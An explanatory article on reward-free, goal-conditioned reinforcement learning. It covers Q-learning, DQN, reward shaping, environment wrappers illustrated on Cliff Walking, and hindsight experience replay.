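# Training agents without a reward by turning ordinary environments into goal-reaching tasks

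## Rewards, goals and what "reward-free" means

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot arm or a grid of squares. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximize the total reward. An engineer usually writes the rule that computes the reward, and that rule determines what the agent learns to do.

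In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a description of a situation along with its view of the environment, and it learns to bring about whichever situation is described. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) applies this idea to environments that were not designed for it. The method leaves the environment's own reward out of training and has the agent practise reaching different situations, so that a user can later direct it to one of them. Nearly all the techniques come from ordinary reinforcement learning, so this section starts there.

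### States, actions and returns

The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, and an observation is the part of it that the agent receives. In a small grid the two are the same, because the number of the agent's square describes the whole state. A single image from a video game, however, may leave out part of the state, such as which way a ball is moving. An action is a move the agent can make. Each step produces a transition, which consists of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. An episode is a sequence of steps that ends when it reaches an ending state or the time limit. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π.

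Training aims at the discounted return, which counts later rewards for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps late counts for 0.81. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ]

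The maximum is over the next actions a′, and E averages over the possible outcomes of taking a in s. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. An agent that has Q* needs no further planning, because it can take the highest-value action in each state.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works this through on five cells in a column. The top and bottom cells end the episode, and the agent moves up or down among the three between them. Entering the bottom cell pays 1, and nothing else pays anything. With γ = 0.9 the values are:

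| Cell | Moving up | Moving down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (upper) | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 (middle) | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 3 (lower) | 0.81 | 1 |

From cell 3, moving down collects the reward, so that move is worth 1. Moving down from cell 2 earns no reward but leads to cell 3, so it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving down from cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving up from cell 2 only delays the reward, so it is still worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, while moving up from cell 1 ends the episode with no reward. If the discount factor γ were 1, both moves from cell 2 would be worth 1, and the agent would have no reason to hurry. At γ = 0, only the last move would be worth anything.

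An agent normally starts without knowing the odds or the rewards, and has to estimate these values from experience. Q-learning does it by nudging one entry after each transition:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves an entry. Murphy traces a run with η = 1 and every entry starting at 0. In the first episode the agent reaches the bottom cell by chance, which changes only the entry for (cell 3, down), to 1. The second episode raises the entry for (cell 2, down) to 0.9, and the third raises the entry for (cell 1, down) to 0.81. The effect of the reward spreads backwards, here by one cell per episode. If the agent had never reached the bottom cell, every entry would still be 0. Researchers call such a reward sparse, and in a large environment the agent may never reach it by chance.

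### Networks, replay and learning from old data

A table needs a row for every state, which is impractical for screen images. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. Its input was the last four frames of an Atari game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output was an estimated Q-value for each available action. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). Using the same design and settings for seven games, the method beat earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. A known weakness is that the targets depend on the network's own estimates. As Murphy explains, estimates can grow without limit when a learner combines function approximation, targets built from its own estimates,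 and data from a different policy. A common remedy is to calculate the targets with an older, frozen copy of the network. Åström and colleagues also use DQN as the learner in their experiments.

The replay buffer stores past transitions. Mnih and colleagues kept the latest million frames and drew 32 transitions at random for each update. They gave three reasons for this. The agent gets more out of the same experience because each transition can serve in many updates. Random draws break up the close resemblance between consecutive frames. And without a buffer, the current policy determines what the network trains on next. If the best-looking action switches from left to right, the training data switch with it, and this feedback can lead the learner to a bad policy or make it diverge.

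Replay requires off-policy learning, which means learning about one way of acting from data gathered while acting in another. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the best next action according to current estimates, whatever the agent did next. (SARSA, a close relative, uses the action the agent actually takes, so it learns the value of the policy being followed, including its random exploration.) The transitions can therefore come from an earlier policy, another system or a human demonstrator. Murphy notes that when the values are stored in a table, the estimates still converge on Q*, provided that every pair of state and action keeps recurring and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Off-policy learning matters even more for goal-reaching, because steps taken on the way to one goal can teach the agent about another. Hindsight relabelling, which treats an attempt as if the agent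 had been aiming for where it ended up, depends on this.

### Why writing a reward is hard

The obvious reward is given only on success. It is hard to get wrong, but it is sparse. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, known as reward shaping, which takes work and can introduce mistakes. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, cite a robotics project that needed a cost function with five fairly complicated, carefully weighted terms to train a policy to stack one brick on another. Designing such a function takes expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people often arrive at a reward by trial and error, which is inefficient if every revision requires gathering new experience.

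Murphy gives a hypothetical example of a misleading reward. Someone training a soccer agent adds a bonus for touching the ball, because good players touch it often. The agent may then learn to touch the ball, step away, and touch it again, without ever trying to win. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, each touch earns 0.1, and γ is 0.99. Touching the ball on every second step forever has a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5, while scoring at once has a return of 1. The agent that keeps touching the ball is therefore maximising its reward correctly, and the fault is in the reward rule.

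A partial fix, which Murphy credits to work from 1999, is to give every state a potential Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If contact with the ball has potential 0.1 and the lack of it 0, then reaching the ball adds 0.099, and leaving it a step later subtracts 0.1, or 0.099 after discounting. The loop therefore gains nothing, and the best policy for the original reward remains the best. But someone still has to devise a helpful Φ, and distance to the target is not a safe bonus for every task. Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewarding an agent for closeness can trap it wherever the route first leads away from the goal, as when it has to back out of a dead end.

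### Making the goal an input

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes the goal g as an input along with the state s. Its value function, Q(s, a, g), also takes the goal and gives the expected return after action a in state s when the goal is g. Suppose the agent is in cell 2 of Murphy's column of cells, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the goal is cell 3, moving down has a value of 1 and moving up has a value of 0.81, because the agent then needs two more moves to reach the goal. If the goal is cell 1, the two values swap, so the best action changes even though the environment behaves the same way.

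Liu and colleagues add three things to the standard problem: a set of goals, a distribution from which each episode's goal is drawn, and a mapping from each state to the goal it satisfies. The commanded goal (called the "desired goal" in the survey) is the one given to the agent at the start of an episode. The achieved goal is the one that a visited state satisfies, whether or not it was commanded. A success test checks whether the two match exactly or whether the distance between them is below a threshold. Training maximises the expected return averaged over commanded goals. A goal can describe only part of the state. In the robot-arm tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues, for example, it is just the target position of a box or puck, within a fixed tolerance.

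The idea is older than deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced DG-learning for goals that change while the agent is running. A companion paper, Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, sets out the method, with a delivery robot that takes new orders as the typical use. In place of a return, DG(s, a, g) estimates the number of steps from s to g, starting with action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. It is 0 if the agent is already at g, and otherwise

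DG(s, a, g) = 1 + E[ min DG(s′, a′, g) ]

The agent takes the action with the smallest number. Since the goal enters this formula only as a label, one observed step from s to s′ can update the estimates for every goal at once, including goals that the agent was not pursuing. Kaelbling reports that with this all-goals updating, the method learned to reach changing goals from roughly a tenth of the data that conventional Q-learning required. However, storing estimates for every goal takes more memory. A world with 100 situations and 4 actions needs 400 entries for a single goal and 40,000 for all of them, and an entry for one goal provides no information about nearby goals.

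Later systems kept the separate estimates but learned them together. Horde (2011) trained a collection of value functions, one per goal, from a single stream of experience. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the collection with a single network that estimates value from both the state and the goal, written V(s, g) or Q(s, a, g). Nearby goals usually require similar behaviour, so what the network learns about one can carry over to another. In one experiment, the network was trained on a random half of the possible goals in a small grid world with deadly lava squares, and its values for the other half were good enough to act on. In a harder experiment, the training goals all lay in three rooms of a four-room maze, and the resulting policy could still reach goals in the fourth. Both worlds were small, and the researchers supplied the correct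 values for the training goals, so the results concern generalisation more than learning by trial and error. Schaul and colleagues set aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from", but an agent without an external reward needs some way to get its goals.

### Two ways to score success

A success test can be converted mechanically into a reward, and two conventions are in use. Schaul and colleagues give a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Andrychowicz and colleagues give 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026), which covers learning from a fixed dataset, still uses the second convention. If reaching the goal is the only thing that ends an episode, both conventions lead to the same policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal three moves away is worth 0.81 under the first and −1 − 0.9 + 0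 = −1.9 under the second, and shorter routes score higher under both.

The choice of signal can change what the agent learns to do when an episode can also end in failure. Take cell 1 of the column, with the bottom cell as the goal. Under the 1-and-0 signal, stepping up into the dead end is worth 0 and walking down is worth 0.81, so the agent walks down. Under the 0-and-−1 signal, the dead end is worth −1, because the penalties stop there, and walking to the goal is worth −1.9. An agent trained on that signal would step into the dead end at once, unless the code keeps applying penalties there. The numerical examples in later sections therefore name the signal they use.

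### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Åström and colleagues call their training reward-free because it ignores the external reward, the number that the environment's designer attached to each step. The training therefore doesn't depend on the designer's opinion about which outcomes are good. Their agent still runs DQN, which cannot update without a reward, so the code around the environment supplies one by checking whether the agent has reached its goal. Someone must still choose a success test and a way of picking goals, though neither has to encode a particular task.

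In a stricter sense, "reward-free" describes learning rules that calculate no reward at all. Kaelbling described DG-learning this way, saying that the goal is explicit and "there is no reinforcement function". That description is fair, but the recursion adds 1 for each step, which works much like a penalty of −1, so DG-learning is closer to ordinary Q-learning than it sounds. Contrastive learning goes further. It trains a network to distinguish states that followed an action from states drawn at random, and assigns no score or penalty to any step.

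Jin and colleagues use "reward-free" for a different problem, in which the reward arrives late. The agent first explores the environment without a reward and records what happens. It then loses access to the environment, receives an arbitrary reward function, and has to calculate a near-optimal policy from its records. They prove that one dataset is enough to do this for any number of reward functions. The number of exploratory episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states, whereas learning for one reward known in advance needs a number that grows only in proportion to it. In a grid of 48 squares, not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes by about 48, leaving aside constants and the dependence on episode length. Their algorithm also uses goals. To cover the environment, it creates a reward of 1 for being in a given state at a given step, learns to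 get there, and repeats this for every state and step. But those policies serve only to collect data, and somebody still has to write the reward that the agent plans for afterwards. The following sections instead cover agents that never receive the external reward during training and learn to reach goals either from a signal of their own or from none.

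## Converting an ordinary environment into a goal-reaching one

An ordinary environment has no way to specify a goal or check whether the agent has reached it. Åström and colleagues add both without changing the environment's own code. They use a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and the environment that changes what passes between them.

### What the wrapper changes

At the start of each episode, the wrapper picks a goal and attaches it to every observation until the episode ends. The possible goals are all the observations that the environment's description allows, and the achieved goal is the observation the agent has just received. The engineer therefore doesn't have to define goals separately for each environment.

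After each action, the wrapper withholds the external reward and tests whether the new observation meets the commanded goal. The learner receives the result as its signal. The episode ends when the test succeeds, when the agent reaches the step limit, or when the environment itself ends it.

Ending on success suits some tasks better than others. *A tale of two goals* (2025) contrasts navigating a maze, which ends when the agent arrives, with balancing a pole, which requires staying in the goal state until time runs out. In *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), episodes have a fixed length and give a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, so the agent has to get there early and stay. The rule used by Åström and colleagues only requires the agent to reach its goal, not to stay there.

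The wrapper extends Stable-Baselines3, a Python library of ready-made reinforcement learning algorithms. Stable-Baselines3's *HER*, the documentation page for hindsight relabelling, lists what an environment must provide. Each observation must be a dictionary with the entries `observation`, `achieved_goal` and `desired_goal` (the commanded goal). The environment also needs a function, `compute_reward`, that scores many pairs of achieved and commanded goals at once. Because this function works on stored goals, the library can rescore a step long after it happened. The library implements relabelling as a type of replay buffer, so it works with several off-policy learners. Åström and colleagues confirmed that their method works with Soft Actor-Critic as well as DQN, both of which are off-policy algorithms.

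The two additions, the success test and the goal selection rule, are separate modules. A user can replace an exact-match success test with a distance test without changing the learner. An older goal wrapper in TensorFlow's documentation requires the user to write a new version for each environment.

### Cliff Walking before and after

Cliff Walking is a small grid world that comes with Gymnasium, a widely used collection of environments. According to Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, the grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, and the observation is the row times 12 plus the column, both counted from 0. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, cell 36, and the episode ends when it enters the bottom-right corner, cell 47. The cells between them, 37 to 46, are the cliff. Stepping onto the cliff returns the agent to cell 36 and gives a reward of −100, and every other step gives a reward of −1.

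Suppose the wrapper picks cell 20 as the goal and gives a signal of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The table compares what the agent receives in the two versions.

| Event | Ordinary version | Converted version, goal 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Observation 36 | Observation 36, achieved goal 36, commanded goal 20 |
| Moves up from the start | Observation 24, reward −1 | Observation 24, achieved goal 24, commanded goal 20, signal 0 |
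| Moves right from the start, onto the cliff | Observation 36, reward −100 | Observation 36, achieved goal 36, commanded goal 20, signal 0 |
| Enters cell 20 | Observation 20, reward −1 | Observation 20, achieved goal 20, commanded goal 20, signal 1, episode ends |
| Enters cell 47 | Observation 47, reward −1, episode ends | Observation 47, achieved goal 47, commanded goal 20, signal 0, episode ends |

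In the converted version, the only penalty for a fall is the time it takes to walk back, and a fall can even save time. If the agent is in cell 34 and the goal is cell 24, walking along the row takes ten moves. Stepping down onto the cliff, which returns the agent to the start, and then moving up takes two. The original reward would total −101 for that route and −10 for the walk, but an agent trained only to reach goals quickly should prefer the fall.

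The conversion also creates goals that no agent can reach. The environment's description lists all 48 numbers as valid observations, but the ten cliff numbers never appear, because an agent that steps onto the cliff is returned to cell 36 before it receives its next observation. By Gymnasium's count, the agent can stand and choose a move in 3 × 12 + 1 = 37 cells, and cell 47, where the episode ends, brings the total to 38. A perfect agent tested once on every number would therefore succeed on 38 of 48, or about 79%.

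Unreachable goals also use up practice time. The farthest reachable cell is 14 moves from the start cell and the average is about 7.5, while an attempt at a cliff cell can run for 300 steps, the limit Åström and colleagues set. If a fully trained agent drew its goals uniformly and every attempt at a cliff cell ran to that limit, about nine-tenths of its steps would go to goals it could never reach. The agent can still learn something from those steps through relabelling.

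### Why every attempt needs an end

The original environment's documentation page gives no step limit, and the agent moves until it reaches cell 47. With a commanded goal such as cell 40, an agent that shuttles between two cells would never finish. Åström and colleagues say they cut episodes off "to allow for hindsight experience replay". This is necessary because of how the library's replay buffer works, as shown in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.her.her_replay_buffer*. The buffer picks substitute goals from the rest of the same episode, so it needs the episode's length. It records that length only when the episode ends, and it draws training steps only from episodes with a recorded length. An episode that never ended would contribute nothing, and if training begins before the first episode is over, the program stops with an error.

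The step limit also affects which cells the agent can reach. With a limit of 10 steps, cell 47 would be out of reach, since the shortest safe route to it takes 13.

The learner also has to treat running out of time differently from a true ending. Suppose the goal is cell 47 and time runs out just as the agent moves from cell 34 to cell 35, one move short of the goal. With the 1-and-0 signal and γ = 0.95, which Åström and colleagues used, that move is worth 0.95. If the learner treated the time-out as a true ending, it would record a value of 0 instead. By default, the Stable-Baselines3 buffer distinguishes time-outs from true endings and lets the learner count the value of the position where time ran out.

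Success needs the opposite treatment. When the buffer gives an old step a new goal, the standard code recalculates the signal but copies the old record of whether the episode ended there. A step that reaches the new goal can then earn 1 without ending the episode. An agent that stays on such a goal by walking into a wall would appear to collect 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20, although reaching a goal should be worth 1. Åström and colleagues adapted the buffer to handle episodes that end on success.

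### Three ways to decide that the agent has arrived

An exact match is the simplest success test, and Åström and colleagues use it for their grid worlds. It cannot produce a false success as long as the observation identifies the state, but it doesn't work well with continuous measurements. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* that an agent generally cannot hit an exact pair of coordinates in a continuous maze, which is why benchmarks accept any position within a set distance of the goal.

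For continuous environments, Åström and colleagues put the difference between observation and goal on a common scale and count anything below 0.1 as success. The choice of scale can determine whether an attempt succeeds, as an example with invented figures and an invented scaling rule shows. A car's position spans 2 units and its velocity spans 0.14. The rule divides each difference by the variable's span and takes the straight-line distance. If the car is 0.1 from the goal position and 0.02 from the goal velocity, the scaled differences are 0.05 and 0.14, the distance is 0.15, and the attempt fails. If the designer had declared a velocity range twice as wide, the distance would be 0.09 and the same attempt would succeed.

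The same threshold is also harder to meet by chance in environments with more variables. With two variables, a circle of radius 0.1 covers about 3% of a square with sides of length 1. With ten variables, a ball of the same radius fills roughly one part in four billion of the ten-dimensional cube, so an agent would almost never enter it by chance.

Distance between observations can also be meaningless. In Cliff Walking, cells 11 and 12 are 12 moves apart, because cell 11 is at the right end of the top row and cell 12 is at the left end of the row below. A distance test on the cell numbers would count reaching one cell as reaching the other. The wrapper avoids this error only because the environment's description marks the observation as a discrete label.

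Distance between images is worse still, since a small object that matters may occupy a handful of pixels. One response is to learn the measure of similarity. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, did this with a system called DISCERN. It draws a goal image from a store of past observations, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and a network converts both the final image s and the goal image g into lists of numbers, e(s) and e(g), each scaled to length 1. The agent's only reward comes at the end:

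r = max(0, e(s) · e(g))

The product is 1 when the two lists are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. To train the network, the researchers mixed the true goal with several decoys from the same store and had the network pick out the true goal from the final image alone. Features the agent can control help with this, because the agent can make them match the goal. The network learns to ignore other features because they don't help it identify the goal.

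In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent learned to put its submarine where the goal image showed it and ignored the fish, which it could not control. A version whose reward was based on pixel distance did not learn to reach goals reliably in Seaquest or in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game. The learned measure can also ignore something a user cares about. On a task with a pole hinged to a cart, the agent matched the cart's position but not the pole's angle. In DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional world seen from the agent's eyes, it lined up the wall and the horizon as in the goal image without going to the right place. These results are from 2018, but better image networks do not by themselves remove the underlying difficulty, which is that an agent and a measure that learn together can converge on an easier version of the goal.

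Warde-Farley and colleagues kept their episodes at a fixed length and warned that ending them early based on a poorly trained measure could damage learning. That warning applies to a wrapper that ends episodes on success. Their evaluation also relied on human knowledge. For the Atari games, they built a detector for the player's character by hand and counted a goal as reached if the character was within 10% of the playable area in each direction.

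Current robotics work often uses a success classifier trained for one task. *PAKT* (2026) has a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, with a fixed cut-off of 0.85 on its output. More general models score a robot from camera images and a written instruction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used scores from one such model, Robometer, to train a simulated robot told to open the middle drawer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that failed by opening a different drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed the share of these failures.

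Robometer scored most failures low because they made little progress, but it scored opening the wrong drawer well because that looked like progress. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%. The researchers largely removed the effect by rescoring each attempt on images in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place. This fix needs no labelled examples, but it needs a way to redraw the scene.

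### What the designer still supplies

Even after the wrapper hides the external reward, the environment still reflects much of the designer's knowledge, including which variables are observed. If the observation included a step counter, an exact goal would specify when to arrive as well as where. The declared bounds set both the scale for distance and the range from which the wrapper can draw random goals. If a variable has no bounds, someone has to invent them. For screen images, a uniform draw within the bounds is almost always visual noise that no game would display.

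Resets are easy to overlook because simulators perform them automatically. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that trained a robot hand to rotate balls. The engineers had to put a funnel under the hand to catch dropped balls, add a second robot arm to pick them up, and script the procedure. Training without resets creates other problems. In a test where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach one corner of an arena, an existing method designed for such training never found the corner. Another method explored the whole arena evenly, so it spent much of its time in places irrelevant to the task. To address this, Yang and colleagues had the robot return regularly to its starting states and to the goals of the final evaluation, both of which someone has to specify.

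The environment's rules for ending an episode preserve some of the designer's views about failure. In Frozen Lake, another grid world that Åström and colleagues converted, falling into a hole ends the episode. Because the agent receives 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, a fall leaves it with no reward unless the hole was its goal, so it learns to avoid holes without being penalized. The agent has much less incentive to avoid falling in Cliff Walking, where a fall only returns it to the start.

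The method is "environment-agnostic" in that the same wrapper goes around each environment and none of its parts contains the original objective. The published tests do not support Åström's broader claim, in the project poster *Autonomous Learning with Goals*, that goal-conditioning can turn "any environment into an open learning environment". They cover only three environments, all fully observed and with discrete actions. The researchers also varied the network, one goal selection setting and the step limit between environments, with a limit of 100 in Frozen Lake and 300 in the other two.

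Others treat suitability for goals as a property that an environment may lack. In *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025) adapt Gymnasium environments for programs that infer what an agent is trying to do. Besides wrappers, they use specialised initialisation and custom classes. Three of the six algorithms in their library run only on environments that can be adapted to goal-conditioning. A January 2026 project description from Malec's own group, *Environment-Agnostic Autotelic Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (NSC), names environment-specific representations as a limit of existing methods. (NSC is a Swedish supercomputing centre, and "autotelic" agents choose their own goals.) By August, a follow-up description at NSC listed eight test environments and new goal selection methods meant to work without such representations.

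### Worlds that change or are only partly visible

Using the observation as the goal works best when the agent can return to what it has seen. Many games generate a new map for every episode. If the agent sees 20 tiles at a time and each is either grass or stone, there are 2²⁰ possible views, about a million, and a view stored in one episode may not exist on a later map. It would then be an unreachable goal, like a cliff cell, except that nobody could list the unreachable goals in advance. Relabelling would still find a success in each old episode, but mostly for views the agent will never see again.

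Matthews and colleagues call such goals "meaningless" in Craftax, a survival game with a new world each episode. They wrote 512 conditions to use as goals, such as standing next to a tree or holding a given number of wood pieces. Many different observations satisfy each condition, and one observation can satisfy several. The same goals can therefore be reused on a new map, but someone who knows the game has to choose the conditions, which is work the wrapper was supposed to save.

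Partial visibility causes a different error. If two corridors look the same, an exact image match counts as success in either corridor, even if the user meant only one. Adding earlier frames to the observation could help distinguish the corridors, but it would also make the goal harder to reach, since the agent would have to match those frames as well as the current one.

Åström and colleagues accept that complex or partly observed environments may need another way to represent goals. One option they raise is to choose goals in an embedding space, where a network summarises each observation as a short list of numbers, as in DISCERN. They are unsure whether this would work, because the summaries change as the network learns, so the same list could stand for different situations early and late in training.

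## Relabelling past attempts with the goals they reached

An agent that has just started practising misses most of its goals. On the converted Cliff Walking grid, a beginner told to reach cell 47 will usually wander until the step limit, and every step it records will carry the same signal. The agent can learn almost nothing from this record about how to reach cell 47, but the record does contain a working route to wherever the agent ended up. Hindsight relabelling uses that route by replacing the original goal in the record with one the agent reached. Andrychowicz and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, Hindsight Experience Replay (HER). Åström and colleagues rely on it because their agents have so much to learn, since each goal may need its own strategy, while an external reward often has one best strategy.

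### How the algorithm works

One round of HER goes as follows.

1. Draw a goal g and let the agent act for one episode with g as part of its input.
2. Store each step (s, a, s′) together with g and a signal, which is 0 if s′ satisfies g and −1 otherwise.
3. Choose some additional goals for each step. The simplest version uses one, the goal that the episode's final state satisfies.
4. For each additional goal g′, recalculate the signal as if g′ had been the goal, and store another copy of the step with g′ and the new signal.
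5. Draw random batches from the replay buffer and update the Q-function in the usual way.

Only steps 3 and 4 are new. They require a success test and a way to read the achieved goal from any state, and the wrapper already provides both.

The learner must also be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for a different goal. Changing the goal afterwards is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. An agent in cell 24 that moves right arrives in cell 25, whether it was heading for cell 47 or cell 26. When outcomes are random, changing the goal can introduce an error because the agent may have reached the new goal by luck. Kaelbling's all-goals updating also relies on the environment responding the same way whatever the goal, but HER picks only a few goals for each step.

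### One failed attempt on the Cliff Walking grid

Suppose the commanded goal is cell 47, and the agent moves from cell 36 through 24 and 25 to 26, where a three-step limit ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and every entry in the Q-table starts at −10, the return of an agent that never reaches its goal (−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10). HER stores the three steps once with goal 47 and once with goal 26. The table shows the Q-values after the learner updates on each step, from last to first.

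| Step | Signal, goal 47 | New Q-value, goal 47 | Signal, goal 26 | New Q-value, goal 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36, up, to 24 | −1 | −10 | −1 | −1.9 |
| 24, right, to 25 | −1 | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| 25, right, to 26 | −1 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

With goal 47, every update gives −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, so the entries don't change. With goal 26, the last step reaches the goal and is worth 0. The step before it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, and the first is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. Every other move still has a value of −10, so if the agent now gets cell 26 as its goal, it will go up and then right twice, which happens to be a shortest route.

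If the table had started at 0, the untried moves in cell 24 would have higher values than the one that worked, and the first step would get a value of −1 instead of −1.9. The learner would have to try those other moves before the values were correct.

The same attempt also passed through cells 24 and 25, so its first step can be relabelled with three goals, its second with two and its third with one. None of this changes a table's entries for cell 47, so with a table, relabelling helps the agent reach that cell only after some attempt has passed through it. A neural network generalises between goals, so the next attempt at cell 47 may get farther along the row, and relabelling that attempt adds goals farther out. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe this as an implicit curriculum, in which the substituted goals start with ones that a random agent can reach and become harder as the agent improves,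 without anyone ordering them.

### Flipping bits and moving boxes

The 2017 experiments on hindsight experience replay (HER) began with a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has n moves to match a random target row. The reward is −1 at each step until the rows match. With 13 bits there are 8,192 possible rows, and an agent acting at random would reach the target at most about once in 600 attempts. With 50 bits, that falls to about once in 22 trillion. DQN solved the problem with up to 13 bits without relabelling, and with up to 50 when HER was added.

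Better exploration would not have closed this gap, because an agent can visit only a tiny fraction of the 2⁵⁰ rows. HER succeeds because the network can generalise from the goals it has practised to new ones. The problem suits the method unusually well, though, since the same rule of flipping a bit that differs from the target works for every goal.

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm had to move a box to a target on a table with its fingers locked. In the sliding task, it had to hit a puck so that the puck stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In the pick-and-place task, the target was in the air, so the arm had to grasp the box. The researchers started half of the pick-and-place training episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found that these starts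 were unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

The agent learned with DDPG, an off-policy method similar to DQN that handles continuous movements. An attempt counted as a success if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or within 20 cm for sliding. DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With the best version of HER, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

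Relabelling also helped when the target was the same in every episode. But the agent learned faster when training used many targets, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on several goals even if only one matters. This supports the premise of the converted environments, that an agent can benefit from practising on goals nobody asked for.

The researchers also tried replacing the success signal with shaped rewards based on the distance between object and target. No version they tried solved any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. They give two reasons: the shaped reward measures something other than success, and it penalises clumsy early attempts. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the penalty is the squared distance, the box is 20 cm from the target, and a beginner's push is equally likely to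 leave it 10 cm or 30 cm away. The average penalty is (100 + 900) / 2 = 500 if the arm pushes the box, but only 400 if it leaves the box alone. Under the success signal, a bad push is penalised no more than leaving the box where it is. These results concern simple, general-purpose formulas. Other projects had succeeded with more elaborate rewards written for a particular task.

Finally, the researchers ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm without further training on that arm. A separate network estimated the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in only 2 of 5 trials because it had learned from exact positions and often failed when the estimate was slightly off. After the researchers retrained it in simulation with random noise of about 1 cm added to the observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Five trials are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show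 that the policy could work on a physical arm.

### Which goals to substitute, and how many

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the substitute goals. The table applies them to the middle step of the Cliff Walking attempt, the move from cell 24 to cell 25.

| Strategy | Where the substitute goals come from | Candidates for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the episode | 26 |
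| Future | Random states later in the same episode | 26 |
| Episode | Random states from anywhere in the same episode | 36, 24, 25, 26 |
| Random | Random states from the whole of training so far | Any cell visited so far |

The first three strategies all solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, but only "future" did so for sliding. The "random" strategy did worst, which makes sense because most states from the whole of training are unrelated to the current attempt, so most of the copies still have a reward of −1. Stable-Baselines3 offers the first three strategies. Its version of "future" can also pick the state the step itself led to, which here would add cell 25.

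Every strategy except "final" has a setting k, the number of relabelled copies made of each original step. The "future" strategy worked best with k at 4 or 8. Performance fell above 8, which the researchers attribute to the shrinking share of steps that keep their commanded goal: 1 in 5 when k is 4, 1 in 9 when k is 8 and 1 in 17 when k is 16. Under the "future" strategy, every relabelled step comes from an attempt that went on to reach its substitute goal. Only the unaltered steps show attempts that missed their goal, and the agent seems to need some of them.

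### Imitating the relabelled attempts

HER still has to learn a Q-function, and learning it can be unstable. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, removed the Q-function. If the attempt that ended in cell 26 counts as a successful trip there, it is also a demonstration of how to reach that cell, and the agent can copy it.

In goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), the agent attempts a goal and records its states and actions. The method pairs each state with every state the agent reached later in that attempt. A network then learns to predict the action taken in the earlier state from the two states and, in the full version, the number of steps between them, h. The agent uses the updated network for its next attempts, and the cycle repeats. A 50-step episode provides about 1,200 training examples. GCSL has no discount factor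 and no second network to keep stable.

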